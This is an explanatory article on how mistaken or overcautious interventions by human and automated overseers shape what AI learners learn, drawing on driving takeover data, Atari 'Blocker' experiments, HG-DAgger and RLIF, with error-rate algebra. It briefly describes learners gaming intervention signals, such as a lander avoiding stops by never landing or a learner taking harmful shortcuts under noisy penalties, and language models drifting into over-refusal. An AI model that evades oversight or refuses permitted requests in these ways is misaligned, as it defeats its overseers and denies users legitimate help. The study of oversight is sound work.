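# What AI learners absorb from overseers' mistaken or overcautious interventions

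## Overseers, interventions and false positives

Developers often have a person or a second program supervise an AI system and stop it, correct it or mark it down, then train the system on the record of those decisions. Self-driving cars and robots learn this way, and chatbots are trained in a related way, with people grading finished answers. Supervisors are sometimes too cautious and stop behaviour that would have done no harm, and the system learns to avoid it.

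Suppose a car driven by a learned model starts to merge into a large enough gap in the next lane. The safety driver, who is there to take over if something goes wrong, mistakenly thinks the gap is too small and brakes. The log records a merge that ended in a takeover, followed by a few seconds of a human slowing down in the original lane. If engineers train the model to copy that log, or to avoid whatever came before a takeover, the car becomes slightly less likely to merge into gaps of that size.

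That merge is invented, but the same problem occurs in real driving logs. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 recordings of drivers taking over from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Some drivers took over too late and others without need, so a model that copied them could learn to react late or to drop good manoeuvres. In simulated scenes built from real drives, the original model succeeded 70.87% of the time. Copying the human trajectories, errors included, raised overall success to 75.30%, although it lowered success from 86.94% to 84.90% in scenes where another vehicle cut in. Copying them selectively, after a separate scoring model had replaced doubtful stretches before the takeover, raised overall success to 81.60%. The 6.3-point gap between the two methods does not measure the harm from unnecessary takeovers, because the selective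 method also repaired the late ones.

### What the learner learns from

The *learner* is the AI system being trained, and the *overseer* is the person or automated system that watches it. An *intervention* occurs when the overseer stops, replaces or penalises one of the learner's actions. The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores what the learner does, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time.

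Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, based a small electric car's reward almost entirely on interventions. The car earned reward for forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took control, so the car did best by covering as much road as possible before the next takeover. It learned to follow a 250-metre stretch of road within minutes. The team recognised that a car with this reward may avoid harder manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK. They also gave the driver an "undo" command to erase runs that ended for reasons other than bad driving, such as somebody else wanting to use the road.

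Human judgement reaches the learner through several kinds of training data:

- **Demonstrations.** A person performs the task and the learner imitates the recording.
- **Corrections.** The learner acts until the person takes over, and the person's actions then become the examples to imitate. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) sets out this loop step by step. The examples can be poor. In the experiment behind *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots, and the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections.
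- **Stops.** The overseer halts or blocks an action, often with a penalty attached. As Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, point out, a stop rules out one behaviour and leaves open what to do instead. Their example is a simulated lander whose overseer stops it for descending too fast near the ground. One learner avoided all such stops by never landing.
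- **Preference labels.** After the fact, a person says which of two outputs is better, or marks a single output as good or bad. Developers often train a *reward model* on these labels, which then scores the learner's later outputs in the person's place.

### Four outcomes and two different rates

An action is either acceptable or not, and the overseer either intervenes or lets it pass, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts in the table come from an example with 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and an overseer who stops 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones.

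| | Action was harmless (990) | Action was harmful (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer intervenes | False positive: about 50 | Correct intervention: 9 |
| Overseer lets it pass | Correct pass: about 940 | False negative: 1 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable actions that the overseer stops, here 5%. It differs from the share of stops that were mistaken. The overseer made about 59 stops that day, and about 50 of them, or roughly 85%, were false positives. If a learner trains only on stops, roughly 85% of its training examples are mistaken interventions.

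The gap comes from the rarity of harm. Write p for the share of actions that are harmful, c for the share of harmful actions the overseer catches and f for the false-positive rate. The mistaken share of interventions is then

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp].

If the overseer stops 90% of harmful actions (c) and 5% of harmless ones (f), the share of stops that are mistaken is one third when a tenth of all actions are harmful, 85% when one in a hundred is, and 98% when one in a thousand is. As a learner improves, its overseer's stops therefore become less reliable, even if the overseer judges exactly as before. Kendall and colleagues noted a separate problem, that interventions become rarer as the car improves and so teach it less. When one action in a hundred is harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall below about 0.9% for correct stops to outnumber mistaken ones.

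Overseers can reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a human watch a learner play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block any move that counted as a catastrophe. They then trained a second network, the "Blocker", to imitate those decisions. They set its threshold so that it would almost never miss a catastrophe, and accepted more false positives as a result. They advised starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the learner could manage the task at all.

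Some interventions do not belong in the table because the overseer was not judging the learner. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with partial automation. They kept 6,206 for their study of driver behaviour, excluding cases where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, or where the context was unclear. A training pipeline that treats every takeover as a correction will label a lot of ordinary driving as mistaken.

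Misidentifying the cause of a takeover can also make the learned policy worse. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt robotaxi takeovers in a simulator and trained one driving policy with a randomly chosen moment as the start of the trouble. In scenes with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing, that policy got stuck in 39% of test cases. The policy trained with the full method, which looked for the moment when another road user did something unexpected, hit nobody in those scenes and got through 82% of them.

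A falling number of interventions does not prove progress. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that failures may be rising at the same time. The overseer may have stopped noticing them.

### Misconception, excess caution and slips

The driver who braked for the merge may have done so for any of three reasons. The driver may have had a *misconception*, a wrong belief about what an action will lead to, such as thinking the car needed more room than it does. The driver may instead have shown *excess caution*, knowing the merge would very probably work but stopping it even though the risk was too low to justify doing so. How low the risk must be to count as excess caution depends on how bad a crash would be compared with a needless stop. Or the driver may have briefly misread the mirror, and would have allowed the same merge on another day.

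McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, put all three into one model. Let V(x) be a safety score for a robot in situation x, positive as long as the robot can still avoid every obstacle even under the worst disturbance. The overseer does not know V and works from a private version, V_S, which rests on the overseer's own idea of how the robot moves. The overseer intervenes when

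V_S(x) ≤ μ + w,

where μ is a safety margin and w is random noise that changes from one judgement to the next. A false positive occurs when this condition holds although V(x) is above zero. A misconception is a difference between V_S and V, caution enters through μ, and slips enter through w. A positive μ is not excessive in itself, since some margin is sensible.

The team first showed people a simulated robot heading for an obstacle and asked them to intervene when they thought it necessary to prevent a crash. Of 440 interventions, 397 came while the robot could still have steered clear. One participant's interventions best fit a robot that could turn only three quarters as sharply as the simulated one. This looks like a misconception, though a fitted curve is indirect evidence of what the participant believed.

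In a second task, participants watched teams of robots, each of which had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle, and removed obstacles that they thought a robot had missed. When the robots swerved at the last safe moment, participants made 12.54 false positives per trial on average. The average fell to 7.31 when the robots swerved where that participant had tended to step in before, and to 4.68 when they gave every obstacle a very wide berth (the last two did not differ significantly). The false-positive rate therefore depends partly on the learner, because the same person makes more mistakes when it is hard to tell what a robot will do.

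The effect of errors on training depends heavily on whether they have a pattern. *Random error* is equally likely for all actions of the same true kind, so every harmless action has the same chance of being stopped. *Systematic error* is concentrated on particular actions or situations. For example, an overseer with a misconception about merging distance repeatedly stops the learner at merges, which teaches it a consistent lesson. Real slips probably fall between the two. In the model above, noise shifts a threshold, so it mostly affects borderline actions and rarely obviously safe ones.

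### Reasonable at the time, unnecessary in the event

A false positive is not always someone's fault. Suppose a driver takes over whenever the chance of a collision reaches one in five. Four in five of the takeovers made at that threshold will interrupt situations that would have ended without a collision. These interruptions are false positives in outcome, but most people would still want the driver to make them.

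Google's early test data look much like this. Fortune (2016) reported that drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times in one reporting period. Google replayed these cases in a simulator and found that the car would have touched something in 13 of them and passed without contact in the other 56, or 81%. A sensible driver with a one-in-five threshold might produce this result, but so might a nervous driver on more dangerous roads, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

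*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports later results from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. Simulations showed no contact in more than 99.9% of cases where an operator switched off automated driving. Only a tiny fraction of those cases had anything to do with safety, so the figure is very weak evidence of how often worried operators were wrong. The paper calls such simulations informative but not definitive, because they depend on a model of how other road users would have reacted.

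Counting false positives requires a *reference label*, a judgement of whether the action was acceptable that the analyst treats as correct. The analyst can base this label on what would have happened without the intervention or on the risk at the time. For example, an overseer might stop a merge that had a one-in-five chance of causing a crash but would have ended safely. The merge was harmless by the first standard and unacceptable by the second, so the same overseer's false-positive rate may differ considerably between the two.

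### Live stops and labels given afterwards

A driver's hand on the wheel and an annotator's click on the better of two answers seem to have little in common. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover both. A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the act amounts to a comparison between stopping here and letting the robot carry on. If r is the reward the person has in mind, the probability of a stop is

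exp(β·r(stop)) / [exp(β·r(stop)) + exp(β·r(continue))],

where β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. For a preference label, the two clips or answers on the screen take the place of "stop" and "continue". A false positive has the same effect in either case: the learner concludes that something harmless was worse than the alternative. When annotators mark down harmless answers, a language model can end up with *over-refusal*, the habit of refusing requests it should have answered. The formula tolerates slips, through β. It has no term for a misconception, because it assumes that the person compared the stop with what the robot was really about to do.

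That assumption is weaker for live stops. An annotator can read the whole output, usually with some time to think, and a second annotator can check the verdict later. A live overseer has to predict the rest of the action, often within a second or two, and a stop removes the evidence needed to check that prediction, because the action never finishes. Silence is also ambiguous, since an overseer who does nothing may approve or may not be watching.

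These differences cause trouble when engineers turn one kind of data into the other. *TakeAD* (2025) describes a method for turning takeovers in simulated driving into preference data, with a rule-based driving program acting as the human expert. Ren and colleagues tried a scorer inspired by that approach on their real takeovers, treating the recorded trajectory as preferred and the model's own plan as rejected. The model's plan was never completed, so nobody knew how it would have turned out. A driving model trained with that scorer succeeded in 76.31% of test scenes. Their own version, which gave lower scores to the recorded stretches leading up to a takeover and left the unfinished plans unscored, reached 81.39%.

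## Why overseers stop harmless behaviour

An overseer usually has to decide whether to stop an action before anyone knows how it will turn out. If accidents are much worse than interruptions, even an overseer who judges every risk correctly will stop a lot of harmless behaviour. Overseers also stop harmless behaviour to protect themselves against blame, or because they are wrong about what the learner's action would do.

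### How likely harm has to be

Let p be the probability that an action will cause harm, C_false the cost of stopping a harmless action and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Stopping the action has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_false, because the stop is a mistake only if the action was harmless. Letting it pass has an expected cost of p·C_miss. Stopping is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

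If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold for stopping an action is a 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, chance of harm. The overseer should then stop actions that are up to 99% likely to be harmless. This assumes the overseer is *well calibrated*, meaning that about 1% of the actions the overseer gives a 1% chance of harm really are harmful.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version, in which each of the four possible outcomes has its own cost. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even if it is probably legitimate. Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. In the formula above, C_false has to be the extra cost of stopping a harmless action rather than letting it pass, and C_miss the extra cost of missing a harmful action rather than stopping it.

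In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses an example from evolutionary medicine to explain why panic attacks and other bodily defences so often go off for nothing. Running away from a noise uses 100 calories whether or not a lion made it, while a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Running is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such responses will be false alarms and still be normal. Strictly, that figure applies only to noises right at the 1% threshold. Some noises are much more likely to be lions, so the share of false alarms across all responses is lower.

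The threshold for intervening also falls as the stakes rise. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses $20 by refusing an honest customer, gains $20 by refusing a fraudster, loses the whole payment if it approves a fraud and earns 2% on a legitimate sale. It should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%. Similarly, a safety driver has reason to intervene at a lower chance of collision when the car is merging at motorway speed than when it is making the same manoeuvre in a car park.

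### Justified and excess caution

An overseer who stops everything above some risk t is acting as if allowing a harmful action were (1 − t)/t times as bad as stopping a harmless one. For a threshold of 0.1%, that ratio is 999. If the true ratio is 99, the threshold should be 1%, so stops at risks between 0.1% and 1% are overcautious. Stops above 1% are justified, including the many that turn out to have been unnecessary.

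Few overseers know this precisely how much harm a needless stop or a missed one would do, and reasonable people can disagree about both. Annotators whose guidelines don't define "harmful" have to decide for themselves. A high share of needless stops doesn't show that overseers are too cautious. When Waymo simulated what would have happened without its operators' takeovers, nearly all the simulations showed no contact, but they also predicted 29 contacts over 6.1 million miles. Schwall and colleagues would have expected an airbag to go off in five of them. A few seconds of unnecessary human driving is worth accepting to avoid a crash like that.

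During training, a needless stop also teaches the learner something false. Suppose it does one unit of harm through delay and ten more through the false lesson, while a miss still does 99. The threshold for stopping rises from 1% to 11/(11 + 99), or 10%. Misses can also mislead a learner, by making harmful behaviour look acceptable, so the right threshold for training could be higher or lower than the one for preventing immediate harm. A driver deciding whether to brake is unlikely to be thinking about either effect.

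Some systems add caution on top of the threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which computer security alerts an analyst should see, then adds a rule that also sends the analyst highly uncertain alerts whose probability is slightly below the threshold. If the probabilities are well calibrated, this counts the uncertainty twice, because the threshold already allows for the chance of being wrong. The extra rule makes sense if the system tends to underestimate the danger of unfamiliar cases.

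Better information is a more attractive way to reduce false positives. Nesse points out that when danger and safety become easier to tell apart, false alarms can fall without any loss of safety. For example, an overseer watches 1,000 merges, 20 of them dangerous, and can't tell which. Each merge carries a 2% risk, so an overseer with a 1% threshold stops them all and makes 980 mistakes. If a better view of the road separates out 800 merges, only one of them dangerous, an overseer with the same threshold lets those 800 pass and stops the other 200, making 181 false stops and one miss. Counting a miss as 99 units of harm and a false stop as one, the total harm falls from 980 units to 280.

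### What a mistake costs the overseer

The formula includes losses to everyone affected, but the overseer bears only some of them. An accident is visible, and somebody may have to answer for it, while a needless stop usually goes unnoticed in the log. If an overseer loses nothing from needless stops, their personal threshold is zero, and it makes sense for them to stop anything that carries any risk.

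The crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the trade-off between false alarms and late interventions. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had designed the car to delay emergency braking for one second after detecting an emergency. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator was supposed to take over, although the car gave no warning. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit and killed a pedestrian, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds before impact.

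When an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a woman, the criminal blame fell on the operator overseeing it. The prosecutor decided that the company was not criminally liable, according to KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, LAist reported. The operator had reportedly been streaming a television show, so this was inattention rather than an honest misjudgement. Still, other safety drivers could easily conclude that they may end up in court for failing to brake, but not for braking needlessly.

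Research on managers suggests that this kind of self-protection is common. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been *defensive*, meaning that they chose an option that better protected themselves over the one that was best for the organisation. The average was 2.5, and 17% of managers said at least half. Managers reported more defensive decisions when their teams responded to failure by looking for someone to blame. The survey can't show that blame was the cause, since the same people described both their decisions and their teams. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, provide firmer evidence from an experiment that gave workplace scenarios to 315 managers. Defensive decisions increased when people felt unsafe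 admitting mistakes and their leader also seemed inauthentic.

None of these managers was supervising an AI system. Medicine may be a closer comparison, because a needless scan protects the doctor who orders it, just as stopping harmless behaviour protects the overseer. The 2018 paper cites a survey in which 93% of US doctors reported practising some form of defensive medicine.

Defensive decisions aren't always cautious, though. In the 2018 paper's example, investors before the 2008 financial crisis bought assets they thought overpriced because everyone else was buying. If a company judged its safety drivers by how rarely they took over, the easiest choice to defend might be to leave the car alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists influences that could make an overseer more or less likely to intervene, including their tolerance for risk, their sense of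 responsibility, the effort of intervening, and the financial and reputational harm from a delay.

### A randomised trial of mistaken beliefs

An overseer with sensible incentives can still stop harmless actions because of a misconception. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this by changing what people believed about a simple world while keeping the goal the same.

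Their 211 participants helped a character called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with 12 to 25 holes. The team prepared 20 such maps and worked out the best route on each under two sets of rules. On stable ground, Elfie always followed the plan. On slippery ground, Elfie had a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole from any tile next to it. Under both sets of rules, each step subtracted 1 point, reaching the cookie added 10 and falling into a hole subtracted 100. With a penalty that large, a planner should take a long detour if they believe the ground is slippery, but walk straight past the holes if they believe it is stable.

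Each participant first saw a map with either dry grass or ice, chosen at random. They rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two example routes and drew some routes as a baseline. They then read one of two messages with "more information", also chosen at random. The safe version described the tiles as stable and the cliff edges as completely safe. The danger version described the tiles as extremely slippery and sloping towards the cliffs. Neither version recommended a route, because the team wanted to change participants' beliefs rather than simply have them follow orders. Participants then rated again, on a five-point scale, how likely Elfie was to slip on a route close to the edge.

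Participants then gave feedback in three games, played in random order with five scored rounds each. In one they chose the better of two routes, and in another they dragged points on a proposed route to correct it. In the third, a version of an off-switch, they could place up to five obstacles on Elfie's route, and each obstacle cut the plan short and forced a new one from that point. Elfie never walked any of the routes, so nobody could learn from the results.

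The team scored feedback by how closely the resulting routes matched the best ones for slippery ground rather than stable ground. They then used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here the perceived risk of slipping. This *indirect effect* is the message's effect on perceived risk multiplied by the change in feedback associated with each unit of perceived risk, and the rest of the message's effect on feedback is the *direct effect*.

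| Estimate | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe message on perceived risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback per unit of perceived risk | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Compared with the danger message, the safe message made people think slipping was less likely. This change in belief shifted their feedback towards the routes that suit stable ground by a little under half a standard deviation (average indirect effect −0.460, 95% interval −0.649 to −0.283).

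The direct effects were also substantial. Perceived risk accounts for a little over half of the message's total effect on grass and about a third on ice. Some participants may have simply gone along with the message's tone, despite its neutral wording. A single five-point rating is also a crude measure of belief, so part of the direct effect may be belief that the rating missed. However, perceived risk's share may instead be overstated, because the team assigned the messages at random but not the beliefs. Another trait, such as general nervousness, might have raised both a person's risk rating and their preference for detours. The baseline measures reduce this problem but do not rule it out.

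The analysis found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. Replacing off-switches with preference labels would therefore probably not remove the effect of a misconception, although a trial of this size could have missed a moderate difference. The analysis also found no significant difference between the two pictures. The estimated indirect effect was larger on grass, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.641 to 0.102, so the true gap could be large or zero.

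The trial shows that feedback follows belief in both directions. People who had read the danger message would tend to block safe routes if the ground were really stable, producing false positives, while people who had read the safe message would tend to let dangerous routes through if it were really slippery. Neither message was the true one, so the trial did not measure a false-positive rate. It also did not measure how often real overseers hold false beliefs.

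The study has other considerable limits. About 81% of participants were undergraduates, their average age was 20, and nearly all were connected to Arizona State University. The two messages were far blunter than most real misconceptions. Participants did not have to react to a moving machine within a second or two. The team also did not train a learner on the feedback, so the study did not test whether mistaken feedback leads to mistaken behaviour.

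Seeing Elfie walk might have corrected some of the overseers' beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that it would always help, because a cautious person could keep stopping the agent before it could show that the ground was firm. A learner that doesn't try to infer the overseer's beliefs would then wrongly conclude that the overseer wants the detours.

### Stepping in when progress stalls

Real overseers respond to more than the chance of harm. For example, they may respond to a robot that seems to be making no progress. *Q-OIL* recorded eight participants, all familiar with remote-controlled robots, as they supervised a simulated arm in three object-handling tasks. The recordings covered 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. *Q-OIL* also trained a reference policy for each task and used its estimates of how close the robot was to success to judge the actions of both robot and human.

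The robot's individual actions were about equally good, by this measure, whether or not the person was intervening. People tended to take over after the robot's progress had levelled off or reversed over several steps, so the takeovers were not concentrated on its worst actions.

The team checked this by predicting interventions in data they had held back. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the interventions, and 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on poor individual actions caught 45%, and 11.4% of its predictions were correct. Random guesses made at the same rate as the human interventions were correct 8.4% of the time. Progress is the better predictor, but it still leaves much of the timing unexplained. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If the team had instructed them to do that, the finding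 partly reflects the instructions.

A late intervention can create a false positive even when the overseer has a good reason to step in. Suppose a robot arm makes a clumsy grasp, achieves nothing for several seconds, and then begins a good second attempt just as the person loses patience and takes over. A training method that penalises the action at the moment of takeover will discourage the second attempt but not the clumsy grasp. A robot that pauses for a good reason could be penalised in the same way.

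The corrections were often poor. The team compared the number of steps the robot would need to finish the task after a given action with the number it would need after the reference policy's choice. The average ratio was 3.16 for human corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations, in which people performed the whole task themselves. About 30% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from success than it had been at the start.

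These figures probably make people look somewhat worse than they were. The reference policy scores a perfect 1.00 by construction, and it may score a different but workable approach too low, such as grasping an object from the other side. The people and the final trained policies both succeeded roughly 70–80% of the time, which the team took as a sign that the two often solved the same task differently. Even so, a learner that copied every correction exactly would copy many detours.

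The team's learning method gives a bonus reward for the human's actions during a takeover. This encourages the robot to try similar actions without treating the correction as the right answer. The method also keeps a second estimate of value that leaves out the bonus, so that the robot doesn't learn to repeat whatever it was doing just before the person stepped in.

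## How an intervention changes what the learner does

Suppose again that a safety driver brakes for a merge that would have gone well. Engineers can train the car to copy the braking, train a second program to brake as the driver did, or penalise the car for whatever it did just before the driver braked. They can also try to keep the stop from affecting the car's later behaviour. The driver's mistake causes different problems under each method.

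### Copying the correction

*Behavioural cloning* trains a learner only to imitate recorded demonstrations. The learner's errors build on each other. A car that drifts slightly ends up in a position that no demonstration covers, so its next error is likely to be larger. In theory, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

A method called DAgger reduces this to growth in proportion to length, as Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, explain. It collects labels in the situations the learner actually reaches:

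1. Train the policy on some demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

People find it hard to say how they would steer a car that isn't responding to them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, warned that this probably makes people's labels worse and can make the system less safe. Their variant of DAgger collects only the corrections a person makes after taking full control. It did better than both DAgger and behavioural cloning in simulated and real driving.

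HG-DAgger records an overseer's mistaken interventions but not the times the overseer correctly lets the learner continue. Suppose the learner starts to merge into the same safe gap 100 times, and the driver mistakenly takes over five times and stays in the lane. The dataset gains five examples of staying in the lane and none of merging, so every new example from that gap is wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 5%. Whether the learner still merges there depends on its original demonstrations and on what it has learned from similar gaps. Under classic DAgger, the driver would label all 100 cases and would presumably answer "merge" in 95 of them. Both methods keep the mistaken examples in the dataset for every later round of training.

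A learner that copies the driver's correction learns only that the driver did something else, not that its own action was bad. The damage therefore depends on the quality of the correction. If the driver interrupts a good merge and then makes an equally good one two seconds later, little is lost. But Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that purely imitating poor corrections can limit how good the learner gets.

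Luo and colleagues ran simulations that fit this account. They trained HG-DAgger with simulated experts of different skill, who took over either when their own action differed enough from the learner's or at random. The random takeovers covered 85% of all steps, so many were probably unnecessary. With the most skilled experts, switching to random timing did not lower the learner's scores, which rose from 73 to 74 on a task of turning a pen with a robot hand, from 80 to 87 with a hopping robot, and from 54 to 113 with a walking one. With the least skilled expert, the score on the pen task fell from 29 to 9. Random timing also gave the learner many more expert actions to copy, which may explain some of the gains.

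### Training a program to do the stopping

Because a person can't watch a learner for millions of steps, Saunders and colleagues let their Blocker, a network that imitated a human's stops, take over supervision of the Atari player. Before the handover, whenever the human blocked a move, the system sent the game a safe move instead and gave the learner a penalty in place of its reward. For each proposed move, the system also stored the situation, the move and whether the human blocked or allowed it. Unlike HG-DAgger, it therefore recorded the human's approvals.

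The Blocker may average out an isolated mistake by the human. If the human repeatedly blocks the same harmless move, the Blocker will probably learn to block it too and keep blocking it for the rest of training. The team also set a low threshold for blocking to avoid misses, so the Blocker stops some moves that the human would have allowed.

A Blocker can also pass its mistakes on to other learners. The team reused their Pong Blocker with several agents of different designs, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden area. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all of the agents still mastered the game.

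As with a human overseer, a larger share of a Blocker's stops are likely to be mistaken as the learner improves. Early in the Pong experiment, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, but this fell to about one in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes. If a Blocker caught every catastrophe and wrongly stopped 0.1% of safe moves, about 14% of its blocks would be mistaken at the first rate and 99% at the second.

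Needless blocks seem to have hurt these agents' performance little, probably because a nearly equivalent move was usually available. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and the agent could avoid it by moving up a moment earlier. In Space Invaders, the human blocked any shot at the player's own barriers. This prevented the agents from cutting a slit in a barrier and firing through it, but they did not appear to use that strategy anyway.

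Errors in the human labels mattered more in a third game, Road Runner. After 16 million frames, the agent found a position at the top of the screen where an early version of the Blocker failed to detect that the agent was about to die. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This shows that a modest amount of relabelling can strongly change a Blocker's behaviour, although the death rate measures misses rather than false positives.

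Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The agents kept causing some, even though in Pong the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win. They attribute this to forgetting. An agent that avoids a bad move stops seeing its consequences, and the network gradually forgets them. The effect of a mistaken penalty might fade in the same way, although they did not test that.

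### Penalising whatever came before a stop

Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF) trains a learner to avoid situations that prompt interventions. If a driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, for example, it is better for the car to learn to stay out of such situations than to copy the driver. Luo and colleagues give the learner a reward of −1 for the step just before each intervention and 0 for every other step, so it looks for behaviour that leads to as few interventions as possible.

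Under this method, a false positive penalises a harmless action and also lowers the value of the actions leading up to it, because reinforcement learning values each action partly by what tends to follow it. If merging often leads to −1, then signalling and moving up alongside the gap lose value too, although nobody objected to either.

RLIF depends much less on the expert's skill than HG-DAgger does. With the hopping robot and an expert at about 15% of the reference score, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger 25. However, RLIF does depend on the overseer stepping in at the right moments. When the simulated overseers intervened at random, its average score across levels of expert skill fell from 78 to 35 on the pen task, from 104 to 67 with the walking robot and from 109 to 91 with the hopping robot. RLIF may have kept learning because the data also contained demonstrations and takeover actions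 that carried no penalty.

Consistently poor judgement did similar damage. In these simulations the overseer used a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from an action, to decide when to step in. With the walking robot and the weakest expert, RLIF scored 103 when the overseer used a strong value function and 34 when it used a very poor one. An overseer with a poor value function roughly resembles a person with a misconception, since both misjudge where the learner's actions will lead.

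RLIF has also worked with a human overseer. A robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding in all 20 test trials after about 20 minutes of training. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of trials. The operator's errors did not prevent learning on either task, but the team did not measure how often the operator stepped in needlessly.

### Random and systematic error

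A little algebra shows why the pattern of an overseer's errors can matter more than their number. Write α for the false-positive rate and β for the share of harmful actions that the overseer misses. Let f be 1 if an action is harmful and 0 if it is harmless (in the earlier formula, f stood for the false-positive rate). Suppose each stop costs the learner one point. A harmless action then loses α points on average, and a harmful one loses 1 − β. Both cases fit one expression:

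expected penalty = α(1 − f) + (1 − β)f = α + (1 − α − β)f.

If the overseer's errors are random, α and β are the same for every action. The first term is then a constant, and the second is the correct penalty multiplied by 1 − α − β. As long as α + β is below 1, the learner is still penalized more for harmful actions than for harmless ones. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the second term is 85% of the correct penalty. If α + β equals 1, the overseer stops harmful and harmless actions equally often, so the penalty contains no information about which actions are harmful. If α + β is above 1, the learner is penalized more for harmless actions than for harmful ones.

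The simulated overseers in *RLIF* follow a version of this rule. They intervene with probability p when the learner's action is clearly worse than the expert's, and with probability 1 − p otherwise. At the typical setting of p = 0.95, both error rates are 5%. The theory requires p > 0.5, or equivalently α + β < 1.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the same multiplier for language models that learn from automatic checks of their answers. Some of these training methods compare each answer with the average for a group of answers, which cancels the constant. (In that literature, rejecting a correct answer is a "false negative", because the checker is looking for correct answers rather than harmful ones. It corresponds to a false positive here.)

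This reassuring result depends on two conditions. The first is that episodes are equally long. Over T steps, of which F are harmful, the expected total penalty is αT + (1 − α − β)F, so each extra harmless step adds α to the expected penalty. With the same error rates, a 30-step route with no harmful actions loses 1.5 points on average, while a 10-step route with one harmful action loses 1.35, so a learner that only minimised penalties would choose the harmful route.

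The other condition concerns task rewards. Suppose a harmful shortcut earns 9 extra points and each stop deducts 10. With a perfect overseer, the shortcut isn't worth taking. With the error rates above, its average penalty is only 8.5 points higher than the harmless alternative's, so the learner takes it. Engineers can correct for this if they know the error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) describes how to build a *surrogate reward*, a replacement whose average equals the true reward. For a simple record of stops, with 1 for a stop and 0 for none, engineers subtract α and divide the result by 1 − α − β.

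When the error is systematic, α differs from one harmless action to another, so it no longer cancels. The expected penalty for a harmless action is the rate at which the overseer wrongly stops it, so the learner ranks harmless actions by how rarely the overseer stops them. More data averages out random error but makes the learner more certain of a systematic error.

### A choice between two routes

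Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route worth 8 points or a long one worth 4. Both are harmless. Each stop subtracts 10 points and leaves the reward for the delivery unchanged.

| What the overseer does | Short route | Long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops neither route | 8 | 4 | Short |
| Stops only the short route, 60% of the time | 8 − 6 = 2 | 4 | Long |
| Stops both routes 60% of the time | 8 − 6 = 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 | Short |

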